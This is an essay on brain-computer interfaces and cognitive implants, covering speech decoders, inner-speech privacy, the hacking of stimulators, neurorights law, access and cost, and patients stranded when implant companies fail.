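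OpenAI published its latest figures in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

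People still do important work there. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If people kept making these judgements, that would be a good reason to enhance those people.

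AI already does part of this work well. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. In some situations, AI also predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. As recently as 2023, the best systems could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds. These results don't show that AI can decide which problems are worth solving, but choosing the next step well is one of the skills a person with an implant might have hoped to contribute.

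### Whether people could merge in time to keep pace

Musk's argument that people need implants to keep pace with AI depends on the implants arriving in time and being enough, and both look doubtful.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's goal for its own product, but independent measurements suggest a similar date. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues calculate that, if this continued, by the middle of 2028 AI would be doing research projects that take people several months. They call the extrapolation tentative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such trends are also becoming harder to track.

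No comparable improvement to brains is due by then. Neuralink's president hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030, but nobody has announced a trial of an implant that would add knowledge or reasoning. If one began in 2028 and the implant took as long to get from first human trial to approval as NeuroPace's device did, it would go on sale in about 2037. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Newer devices may be improving faster than that, but they would have to improve many times faster to match AI.

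AI might speed up the development of implants too. Chan and colleagues mention a more speculative possibility, that it could hasten brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. AI could certainly help with decoders and materials, and it might replace some animal experiments with simulations. It would do less to shorten trials and review, which took nine years for NeuroPace's device, much of that time spent following patients. If AI could develop cognitive implants quickly, it would probably already be more capable than the people waiting for them.

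Even if a good implant were ready in time, its users would fall behind AI. If AI did research a thousand times as fast as an unaided person, someone whose brain still did a tenth of the work would be at most ten times as fast as she was without the implant, and the AI would still be about a hundred times faster than her. Reducing her brain's share to a thousandth would bring her to about half the AI's speed. Her mind would then be mostly machine, and Bostrom's argument that a full brain prosthesis is simply AI would apply to her.

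Musk might reply that AI could develop more slowly than these forecasts suggest, because progress stalls or because governments and companies hold it back. There would then be more time to develop implants, but keeping pace with AI would also be less urgent. The argument is strongest if AI becomes good enough to help design implants and then stays near the human level for a decade or two. A person with a cognitive implant might then be among the most capable minds in the world for years. Companies might keep AI at that level by agreeing to limit its capabilities, but the implants themselves would not keep it there.

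Keeping pace could also mean just understanding what AI is doing well enough to make sensible decisions about it. A legislator doesn't have to think as fast as an AI to decide whether a hospital should use it, but she does need a summary she can trust and enough time to consider it. An implant that improved her memory might help, but better explanations from the AI and a rule that it must wait for her answer would also help, without requiring surgery.

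## Autonomy and control when part of a mind is a computer

A legislator with a cognitive implant might understand a bill better than her colleagues, but her voters would want to know whether her vote was her own. The implant's software might have suggested it, the manufacturer might have monitored her thoughts as she decided, or someone might have altered her opinion by adjusting a setting. These problems concern who makes a decision, who can read the thoughts behind it and who can alter them, and a device can raise one without the others.

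Questions of authorship and reading already arise with implants that only read from the brain. Altering a mind directly requires a device that writes to the brain, so the two-way implant is the lowest level of integration at which this is possible. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that current speech implants work in only one direction. A hacker who took over Casey Harrell's implant could make it say things he didn't mean, but couldn't use it to change his beliefs. Most of the evidence about altering minds comes from deep brain stimulators, which write to the brain.

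### Where a speech implant chooses the words

Suppose Harrell is making up a story for a child and tries to say that a farmer "put on his goat". Based on Card and colleagues' report about his system, the sentence would go through four steps.

1. As he mouths the words, a decoder estimates how likely it is that he is making each of the sounds of English. The mouth forms *g* and *k* in the same way, except that the vocal cords vibrate for *g*, so the two may be hard to tell apart. Suppose the brain signal favours "goat" over "coat" by three to one.
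2. A language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which, scores the possible sentences. Suppose it rates "coat" 300 times as likely as "goat" after "put on his". Combining the two estimates gives odds of 100 to 1 for "coat", which appears on the screen.
3. When Harrell stops, the software goes over the whole sentence again, and a larger language model ranks the best candidates. It probably prefers "coat" too.
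4. Harrell can correct the word with his eyes or a cursor, rate the sentence's accuracy, and have a synthetic version of his old voice read it out.

The machine chooses at the second step, where patterns in other people's writing outweigh the signal from Harrell's brain. Usually this helps him. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the decoder in an implant tested in 2023 got 19.7 per cent of speech sounds wrong. If those errors were independent, 58 per cent of four-sound words would contain at least one. With a language model, the system got only 23.8 per cent of words wrong.

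Sankaran, Moses and colleagues argue in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) that protecting users' agency doesn't necessarily mean restricting language models. As long as a model brings the output closer to what people mean, it gives them more control. This is convincing for the average sentence. But the model is most likely to replace people's intended words when they say something unusual, such as a joke, a rare name or an opinion few others hold, and those are often the sentences they most want to get right.

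The errors can also be hard for anyone else to spot. One of Harrell's decoded sentences read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He rated it mostly correct, but a listener couldn't have known which part was wrong. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) warns that fluent output may go beyond what the brain signal supports, and recommends that researchers measure how much of a decoder's performance comes from the language model.

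Sankaran and colleagues compare today's language models to autocorrect rather than autocomplete, which would produce words the user hadn't yet tried to say. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which a model trained on a person's own writing would turn a simple decoded intention into fluent speech in that person's style. A woman who meant only "no" might hear her own voice turn down a dinner invitation with an excuse the model had made up, such as that her cat was ill.

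Users can take back some control by checking the output. In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, Harrell changed about one word in eight. He also decides whether a profanity filter is on. His decoder learns from sentences he has marked as correct, so if he accepted sentences that were only nearly right to save time, he would gradually train it to produce its own wording instead of his.

*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) distinguishes control over whether a message goes out from control over how it is expressed. A confirmation step lets users decide whether to send a message, but it takes time and can interrupt a conversation. A system that turns brain signals straight into sound leaves no time for corrections. Sankaran and colleagues would let each user choose between speed and accuracy to suit the occasion. Someone might accept a few wrong words when chatting with friends but insist on checking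 every word of her testimony in court.

### An implant that calls on an AI assistant

In October 2026 Neuralink demonstrated a prototype that leaves more decisions to the computer. A participant named Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years, imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the AI assistant Grok carries it out on his computer. In the demonstration, Grok opened YouTube. Yeni Akit's *Yapmadıkları bir bu kalmıştı! İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı* (2026) reports that he also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) reports that engineers built this and other features during a 72-hour stay at his home.

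According to the same report, a task done with a cursor may take dozens or hundreds of small movements and clicks, and the user chooses and watches each one. With Grok, he supplies a single intention and the AI works out the steps.

That hardly matters when the task is opening YouTube, but it would matter more if Kenneth asked Grok to answer a letter from his landlord about a rent increase. Grok would have to decide whether to apologise, argue or offer a compromise. Kenneth would be the author of the request but not of the letter, like a manager who leaves the wording to an assistant. The same would be true of anyone who gave Grok that instruction by phone, so the implant itself doesn't weaken his authorship.

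The implant matters more when Kenneth wants to stop a task. Most people can close a laptop, but he might have to cancel through the same decoder that misunderstood him. Sankaran and colleagues recommend a separate control signal for cancelling, such as an attempted hand movement, which a decoder can easily tell apart from speech. He could also use it to approve anything irreversible, such as a payment.

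With a cognitive implant, Kenneth might veto a suggestion too late. He can see that a letter on a screen is a draft and reject it. But if a suggestion came to mind like one of his own ideas, he might act on it before thinking to ask where it came from. For his decisions to remain his own, he would need some way to tell which thoughts the implant had supplied.

### What stimulators do to the sense of self

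In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported that a Dutch patient known as Mr B, who had a brain stimulator for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, had developed a sudden passion for the music of Johnny Cash. He had never particularly liked it before, and he went back to his old favourites when the stimulator's battery ran down. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions more serious changes, such as patients with Parkinson's disease becoming hypersexual or apathetic.

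Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In 2006 Yves Agid, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported that 19 of 29 interviewed patients with stimulators for Parkinson's disease said they felt strange or unlike themselves after the operation. But in 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had built a large literature on very little evidence. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, they found that 21 of 64 empirical papers identified personality changes, and judged that only eight of the 21 provided significant evidence.

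Eight out of 64, or 12.5 per cent, is a share of papers and doesn't show what share of patients change. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree with Gilbert that the changes are relatively rare. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* describes them as typically mild and temporary, and says doctors can deal with them by adjusting the stimulation. The evidence is still limited. Of the 77 publications from the past ten years covered in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces and only two presented quantitative data.

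The cause is also in dispute. None of the eight studies had a control group, so recovery from the illness, rather than the stimulation itself, may have changed the patients. Someone who has been ill for ten years may find that she no longer needs her husband's care and that neither of them knows how to behave. Pugh and colleagues explain that this is hard to test because when doctors switch a stimulator off, the illness often returns as the personality change disappears, which fits both explanations. A better experiment would compare these patients with others who had recovered equally well without stimulation, but there are few such people because doctors mostly use stimulators when nothing else has worked.

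Pugh and colleagues think a change of personality matters to the patient whatever caused it. This seems the right view for a doctor, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a device can change what people want. Cases like Mr B's are the most informative on that question, because relief from OCD doesn't explain his taste for Johnny Cash, which he had only while the current was on.

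Some changes are welcome. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change in the person may be part of recovering from OCD, since the treatment is meant to change thoughts and behaviour. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) adds that a patient may dislike a change and still feel that it has made her more like her real self. *Losing Meaning* describes patients who insist they haven't changed, or are back to their old selves, when their families see someone different.

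A stimulator can affect the decision whether to keep using it. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but made him manic. With it off, he was bedridden but able to make decisions. His doctors asked him then what he wanted, and he chose to have it switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Pugh and colleagues point out that stimulation usually continues until somebody stops it, so most patients decide about it while under its influence. People who take pills can regularly judge the treatment as it wears off.

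### Reading inner speech

A speech implant needs to pick up only the words its user is trying to say, but it may also pick up words the user just imagines saying. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with paralysis, including Harrell, who all had electrodes in the area of the brain that controls movement. When the participants imagined saying a word, the activity in this area resembled a weaker version of the activity when they tried to say it aloud.

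Three of them then imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder turned these into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining was less tiring.

In these tests the participants wanted the computer to read their inner speech. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been told to produce. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, and the decoder picked up number words that tended to increase as they counted. When the researchers asked them to think of something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. The researchers didn't publish this output, partly because it might have been private and partly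 because they couldn't tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts.

The researchers tested two protections. The first was to train a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. This worked well on recordings and didn't make the decoding of attempted speech less accurate, but they hadn't yet tried it live. The second was a mental password for people who wanted to use inner speech. The system stayed locked until the user imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", a phrase that rarely comes up by accident. One participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, tried this 80 times, half with the password. The system correctly responded or stayed silent 79 times.

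That is a very good result for a first test, but it might not be good enough for everyday use. Harrell averaged about 410 sentences on each day he used his implant. If a password failed once in 80 sentences, it would fail about five times a day, and some of those failures might reveal something private.

A password also prevents only accidental decoding. The computer has to analyse inner speech to detect the password, so whoever controls the software could decode inner speech without it. The greater risk to privacy at present may be the record of what users meant to say. The researchers save Harrell's brain signals and decoded sentences to improve the decoder, except when he turns on a privacy mode. They have nearly two million words from his conversations, many of them with his family, and have not made the transcripts public.

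At higher levels of integration, people could keep less of their thinking private. A cognitive implant would have to read some of its user's memories and reasoning to work, and linked brains would send them to someone else.

### How someone could alter a mind through its device

Doctors adjust a stimulator by changing the strength, frequency and length of its pulses and choosing which electrodes deliver them. An attacker could use the same controls. Switching the device off could bring back a patient's tremor within minutes, while a stronger current might cause involuntary movements or damage tissue. Stimulating a slightly different spot might change the patient's mood. Newer electrodes can steer the current, which helps doctors avoid side effects but would also help an attacker cause them.

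In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues in Belgium worked out how a widely used stimulator communicated with the device that doctors use to program it. The messages were not encrypted, and nothing checked who had sent them. The researchers showed that they could send their own with inexpensive radio equipment. Since 2023, companies seeking US approval for connected medical devices have had to show regulators how they will find and fix such weaknesses.

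Some newer brain stimulators adjust themselves in response to brain activity. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised possible effects on personality and identity. One worried that someone could manipulate a patient's personality or behaviour "either inadvertently or maliciously". An attacker could change the rule that determines when the device sends pulses, rather than sending them directly, so that it treated ordinary sadness as a symptom.

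A two-way implant could give its user the false sensation that a robotic hand had a firm grip on a cup. An attacker who controlled a visual implant might be able to erase a car from the user's view. With a cognitive implant, the attacker might add a false memory of agreeing to a contract.

The manufacturer could do any of this without breaking in, because it writes the software. Updates often help users a great deal. Noland Arbaugh got back control of his cursor after Neuralink rewrote its software, and a company can't repair a security flaw in a device it can't update. But updates could also make changes that users wouldn't have chosen.

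Small changes might go unnoticed for years. In the example of the farmer, the language model's probabilities outweighed the signal from Harrell's brain. Suppose an update made a sponsor's soft drink five times as likely in the model as its rivals. People who named a drink clearly would still get the right word, but unclear signals would tend to be decoded as the sponsor's brand, and each case would look like an ordinary decoding error. Musk's companies make both Neuralink's implant and Grok, so the same owner could influence how the system interprets a request and how it carries it out. There is no evidence that Neuralink has done anything like this.

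One safeguard would be to let users refuse an update or return to an earlier version without losing security fixes. Independent testers could also run the old and new versions on the same recorded brain signals and compare the output. With stimulators and cognitive implants, an update that changed a user's preferences might also change whether she minded, so someone who knew her well might have to judge the result.

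### What the law protects in late 2026

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. Under the amendment, science and technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and legislators must give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. Voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so the provision is still in force.

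Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, had bought a headband that recorded electrical activity from his scalp. Emotiv, the American company that sold it, kept his data on its servers and said it could use anonymised data for research. The judges unanimously ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. They held that using the data for research required specific consent even if the company had removed his name.

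In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have passed laws on neural data. Connecticut's, the newest, took effect in July 2026. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their general privacy laws protect, while Montana extended its law on genetic information to cover it. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so it might not cover data from a headband that measures concentration. California's law covers signals from nerves anywhere in the body, but Connecticut's covers only those from the central nervous system.

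UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, the agency asks governments to require explicit consent, warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity, advises against non-medical use by children, and calls for rules on products that might influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

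Most of this law concerns reading data from the brain. The American state laws regulate what companies do with data, so they would do little for someone whose implant was reprogrammed without any data being collected. Chile's provision and UNESCO's recommendation are broader, but the Chilean case was also about data.

### New rights or existing ones

In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights concerning neurotechnology. People would have the right to decide whether to use it, and rights to mental privacy, mental integrity, and psychological continuity. The last would protect them from unwanted changes to their personality. Others have since suggested longer lists, and all these rights are usually called "neurorights".

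Supporters argue that existing law developed when people could access someone's mind only through what that person said or did. Privacy law relies heavily on consent, which people often give by clicking through terms they haven't read. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such rights, examined the policies of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Supporters also think rules are easier to set before an industry depends on the practices those rules would ban.

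The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz is among the critics of these proposed rights. Human rights treaties already protect privacy and freedom of thought, and the European Union's charter also protects mental integrity. Adding new rights could suggest that the existing ones don't apply to brains, and having too many rights might weaken each one. Some of the proposals are also vague. A right to free will, which appears on one list, would require judges to decide what free will is. A right against any change to one's mental state would cover advertising and perhaps films that make people sad.

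The critics have the better argument when it comes to reading data from the brain. Girardi complained that a company had kept his personal data and used it without proper consent, and an ordinary data protection law with strong enforcement could have dealt with that. The Chilean court relied on general privacy rights as well as the new provision.

The case for a new right is stronger for altering a mind. Suppose a company sent out an update that made its users slightly more content and less likely to complain. It would have taken no data and caused no physical injury, and the users might have agreed to "improvements" when they signed up. Freedom of thought ought to cover this, but courts have rarely had to decide what counts as interfering with it. European law on AI already bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the company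 could argue that its users were happier. A right to mental integrity would give the users a clearer claim. They would probably benefit more from a specific rule against changing what a device does to a person's mood or memory without first asking her about that change.

### Losing control without a superintelligence

If most adults had cognitive implants and one company could adjust what they wanted or remembered, elections, contracts and criminal trials would not work as intended, because they assume that people's choices and memories are their own. Human affairs would no longer follow their earlier pattern, even though nobody had become more intelligent.

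This would still fail most of the tests for a singularity. It needn't speed up growth or start a self-improvement loop, and it might make people easier to predict, at least for the company. It comes closest to meeting the test of a new level of organisation. Linked brains fell short mainly because the people linked would keep their own aims, but a company that could change those aims could remove the conflict between them. If the users also came to depend on the system and took on specialised roles within it, they would be more like the cells of a body than the citizens of a country.

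Dictators and cult leaders have controlled what people believed for thousands of years without causing a singularity. But they have had to rely on persuasion and fear, and their subjects could hide their real opinions until they had a chance to act on them. A regime that could read minds would find the dissenters, and if it could also alter minds, it could turn them into supporters. The best reason for comparing such a regime to a singularity is that it might last far longer than any before it.

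Using brain implants to change what millions of people believe or want would require a device that could alter particular beliefs or desires, and no such device exists. Today's stimulators affect mood crudely and differently in each patient, and doctors may need months to find the right settings. Millions of healthy people would also need to have the implants. Sending the changes to all of them would be easier, since phone companies already update millions of devices overnight.

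## Access to brain-integrated computing and dependence on it

If workers without cognitive implants kept losing jobs to workers with them, nobody would need to force people to get implants. Vinge argued for intelligence amplification in 1993 and hoped it would prove clearly safer than AI, but he ended up less sure, partly because amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

He thought a ban wouldn't help, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. His one consolation was that losing a competition is less deadly than it used to be, because losers now copy the winners' tricks or join their enterprises. Whether people could copy an elite with implants would depend on what the implants cost and how quickly surgeons could fit them.

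### Who would gain from an implant

A hypothetical cognitive implant costs $100,000, lasts ten years and makes its user a fifth more productive. A lawyer who earns $200,000 a year would earn an extra $40,000 a year and recover the cost in two and a half years. A cleaner who earns $30,000 would earn an extra $6,000 a year, or $60,000 before the implant wore out, so even with a loan it wouldn't pay for itself.

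The lawyer could spend her extra income on the next version, or on implants for her children. Her rivals would lose clients until they got implants too. Once they all had them, competition would probably push their fees back down, and each would have paid $100,000 to earn roughly what she did before. A lawyer who refused brain surgery might have to change careers.

However, early users might not keep their lead. Vance writes that Noland Arbaugh knew the first Neuralink implant would be the worst one the company ever made. An old implant is harder to replace than an old phone. Van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* that scar tissue from an implant or its removal may rule people out for later models. People who waited five years could therefore overtake those who went first. A lasting elite would more likely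 be people rich enough to wait for a good implant and then buy it at any price.

How much this matters depends on what the implant is for. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional" for goods whose value depends on other people not having them. If a hundred applicants for ten places at a medical school all bought the $100,000 implant, they would spend $10 million in total and still be competing for ten places. But a man with dementia whose implant let him recognise his daughter again would lose nothing if his neighbour got one too. Some benefits would reach people without implants, for instance if a scientist's better memory helped her find a new vaccine.

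Many uses would bring both kinds of benefit. The medical students might become better doctors as well as better competitors, so a government that banned their implants would stop a wasteful race but could leave their future patients with less capable doctors. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* calls for a halt until researchers properly understand what such devices do to the mind. It argues from privacy, health and mental integrity, but a halt would also delay the race.

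Vinge's objection to bans is weaker for implants than for software, because a program can cross a border in seconds, while an implant requires a surgeon, a hospital and years of aftercare. Still, Phil Kennedy got his implant in Belize, and rich people could also go abroad for one. A government that thought implants would give its rivals better weapons designers might not want a ban.

### Whether prices would fall

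Kurzweil usually replies to worries about inequality that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that it is cheap by the time it works well. Mobile phones fit this description. The cochlear implant is a better comparison for brain-integrated computing, because it also requires surgery and sends signals into the nervous system.

American regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984. More than forty years later, the device, the operation and the training that follows still commonly cost between $50,000 and $100,000 in the United States, though insurers often pay much of this. The hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng put the number of implants worldwide at about a million in 2022. Tens of millions of people have hearing loss severe enough that an implant is worth considering.

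Government purchasing can lower prices sharply. China's national purchasing scheme recently cut the price of a cochlear implant from more than 200,000 yuan to around 50,000. But a low price doesn't guarantee access. In Britain, where the National Health Service pays, Christopher Raine estimated in 2013 that about 94 per cent of the children who could benefit had an implant by the age of 17, compared with about 5 per cent of the adults who could. Deaf children usually see specialists early, while many adults either don't want an operation or never hear that they qualify. In poorer countries, many families can't get the surgery or can't afford new batteries and processors afterwards.

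Implants spread beyond the rich, but far more slowly and unevenly than phones, and mainly where someone other than the patient pays. An implant for healthy people would have a weaker claim on public money than one that lets a deaf child hear.

Cochlear implants also show how a device can put pressure on people who don't want it. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf in the United States condemned regulators' decision to allow implants in children, though it later softened its position. Many of its members regarded deafness as a culture with its own languages, and didn't think it needed a cure. As more deaf children get implants, fewer attend schools that teach in sign language, and the remaining children have fewer people to sign with, which may lead their parents to choose implants too.

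### The arithmetic of spread

One per cent of the world's eight billion people is 80 million. The time it would take to give that many people implants depends on how many operations surgeons can do each year and how long the implants last.

| New implants each year | Years to fit 80 million | Most in use at once if each lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 80 | 10 million |
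| 8 million | 10 | 80 million |

Even 10,000 brain-computer implants a year would be an enormous increase. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people who received implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, or fewer than three a year. A broader count came to 214. Neuralink reportedly hopes to operate on 20,000 people a year by 2031. At that rate, it would take 4,000 years to reach 80 million people.

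Surgeons can perform a well-established operation a million times a year. In a survey for 2009, half a century after the first pacemaker, Harry Mond and Alessandro Proclemer counted just over a million pacemaker operations. About a quarter of them were replacements, which is why the last column of the table matters. If an implant lasts ten years and surgeons do a million operations a year, eventually every operation will be a replacement, and the number of implants in use will never pass ten million.

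The rate could keep growing. If surgeons fitted 10,000 implants a year and doubled that every two years, they would reach 80 million in about 24 years, ignoring replacements. By then they would be doing about 20 million operations a year. The world has about 50,000 neurosurgeons, so each would have to do more than 400 a year besides their existing work. Neuralink's robot already inserts the electrodes, but a surgeon still opens the skull.

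Safety would also have to improve. Xing and colleagues report that 14 people in the long-running BrainGate trials had 68 device-related problems over a combined total of about 33 years of use. Most were minor, but six were serious. At the same rate, 80 million users would have about 14 million serious problems a year. Those trials used an older device with a connector through the skin. Newer implants ought to be safer, but they would need to be much safer before healthy people bought them in such numbers.

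These figures make it hardest for brain-integrated computing to meet definitions of the singularity that require the whole of society to change. Humanity could hardly be said to have merged with machines if 99 per cent of people had not. The superintelligence definition requires only one superintelligent person, and a self-improvement loop might require a few hundred enhanced engineers. Those engineers could also transform the lives of people without implants, much as a few thousand chip designers already have. But if implants worked well and spread slowly, Vinge's elite would have decades to use its advantage.

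A device that required no surgery could spread much faster. Phone makers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. A headband that sold 100 million a year would reach 80 million people in less than ten months, and users could replace it whenever a better one came out. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* notes that people still worry about inequality with non-invasive devices, even though they are easy to get. A larger problem is that today's headbands read the brain poorly and don't improve anyone's reasoning. If the good devices had to be implanted and the cheap ones were worn on the head, almost everybody might own a brain-computer interface, but only a few people would have one that made much difference.

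### What happened when devices failed or companies closed

People who get an implant depend for years on whoever maintains it. Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) recounts what happened to Barbara Campbell and other users of the Argus II, a retinal implant from the Californian company Second Sight that turned the view from a camera into a pattern of 60 pixels. Campbell had used hers for four years when, in 2013, she heard a few beeps while changing trains in the New York subway at rush hour and her artificial vision disappeared. The device failed while Second Sight was still in business, and it never worked again.

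More than 350 people received the Argus II. In July 2019 Second Sight told them that it would stop making the implant but would continue to support it as before. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its equipment. It didn't tell the users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, found out when he phoned his therapist and learned that she had just lost her job.

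Doerr's doctor later wanted him to have an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but Doerr couldn't find out whether the scan would be safe. He says that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, compares the case to "bricking", in which a smart device stops working once its maker stops supporting it. An implant is harder to remove than a household device such as a smart doorbell.

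According to Uni Nova, the University of Basel's magazine, more than 700 people with severe headaches also lost access to the software that controlled their implants when the American company Autonomic Technologies ran out of money in late 2019.

Rita Leggett lost a brain implant that still worked. She had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three and rarely left the house alone. In 2010 she joined an Australian trial of the implant, made by the company NeuroVista. It monitored her brain and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take a drug in time. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she went from about three seizures a month to none during the two-year trial.

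Then NeuroVista failed to find investors and closed. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and nobody would be left to handle a fault or an infection. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband offered to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to have the implant removed. Her seizures came back, and years later she still described the implant as a lost part of herself. Marcello Ienca, a co-author of the case report *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, compared removing such a device without consent to removing an organ.

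Not everyone became so attached. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four felt more confident or in control, including one, apparently Leggett, who said that the device "became me". Another ignored the warnings. The sixth became depressed because the device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel ill all the time, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. A rule that favoured keeping implants would have suited Leggett but not the sixth participant.

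Arbaugh's case ended better because the company stayed in business. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows that when his electrode threads slipped, his cursor control fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2. About 870 of his 1,024 electrodes had stopped working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. He asked whether the company could remove, repair or replace the implant, but its medical team preferred to avoid another operation. Rewritten software soon brought him back to about 8 bits per second with roughly 150 working electrodes. In an update on its second participant, Neuralink said it had seen no threads pull out of that man's brain.

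A device can also become unusable when nothing has visibly broken. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of the implant gradually became unreliable and she stopped using it, although technicians found no fault.

### Five kinds of lock-in

People can't easily give up an implanted device, most obviously because removing it requires surgery. Removal brings new risks, but leaving a dead device in may prevent a patient from having an MRI scan or a newer implant. The price list in China's Hubei province may slightly encourage removal. Zhao and Lin (2026) point out in *Consent in flux* that it sets a fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface, while users have no equivalent arrangement for maintaining one. In March 2026,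 China became the first country to approve such an implant for routine clinical use, so more people will soon have to choose between removing an implant and keeping it.

Users who need replacement batteries depend on their supplier. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that a single operation to replace a brain stimulator's battery can cost more than $15,000, and that insurers usually don't pay for experimental devices. Brandy Ellis, who has a stimulator for depression, has had her replacements covered so far. According to Cavuoto, the editor of a neurotechnology newsletter, she told a meeting that she couldn't switch to another company's device if her own supplier let her down.

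Software can be just as hard to replace. If Casey Harrell could not take the recordings used to train his decoder to another company, he would have to start the training again.

The brain also adapts to the decoder it uses. In 2009 Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena found that monkeys who used the same decoder every day developed a stable pattern of brain activity for moving a cursor. When the researchers scrambled the decoder, the monkeys' control collapsed. They could learn a new decoder with practice, so this kind of lock-in is temporary, but a person who depended on an implant to speak might find even a few weeks of relearning very hard.

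People can also lose skills they no longer practise. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, they found a growth in 28.4 per cent before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. But those doctors had used AI on a screen for only a few months. A woman whose implant had done her arithmetic since childhood might never have learned to do it, and switching the implant off would not give her the skills she might have developed without one.

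### Who would pay for lasting support

A duty to support users can't be enforced until someone defines what counts as breaking it. Michael Okun and colleagues searched 734 articles and found only seven that helped define abandonment. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarises the definition they then agreed with other experts. A provider abandons users by leaving out basic parts of the consent process, by failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime, or by ignoring urgent needs that make the device unsafe or ineffective. Whether a failed research trial counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances. Second Sight's silence fits this definition easily. NeuroVista's case is harder to classify because its participants knew they were in a trial.

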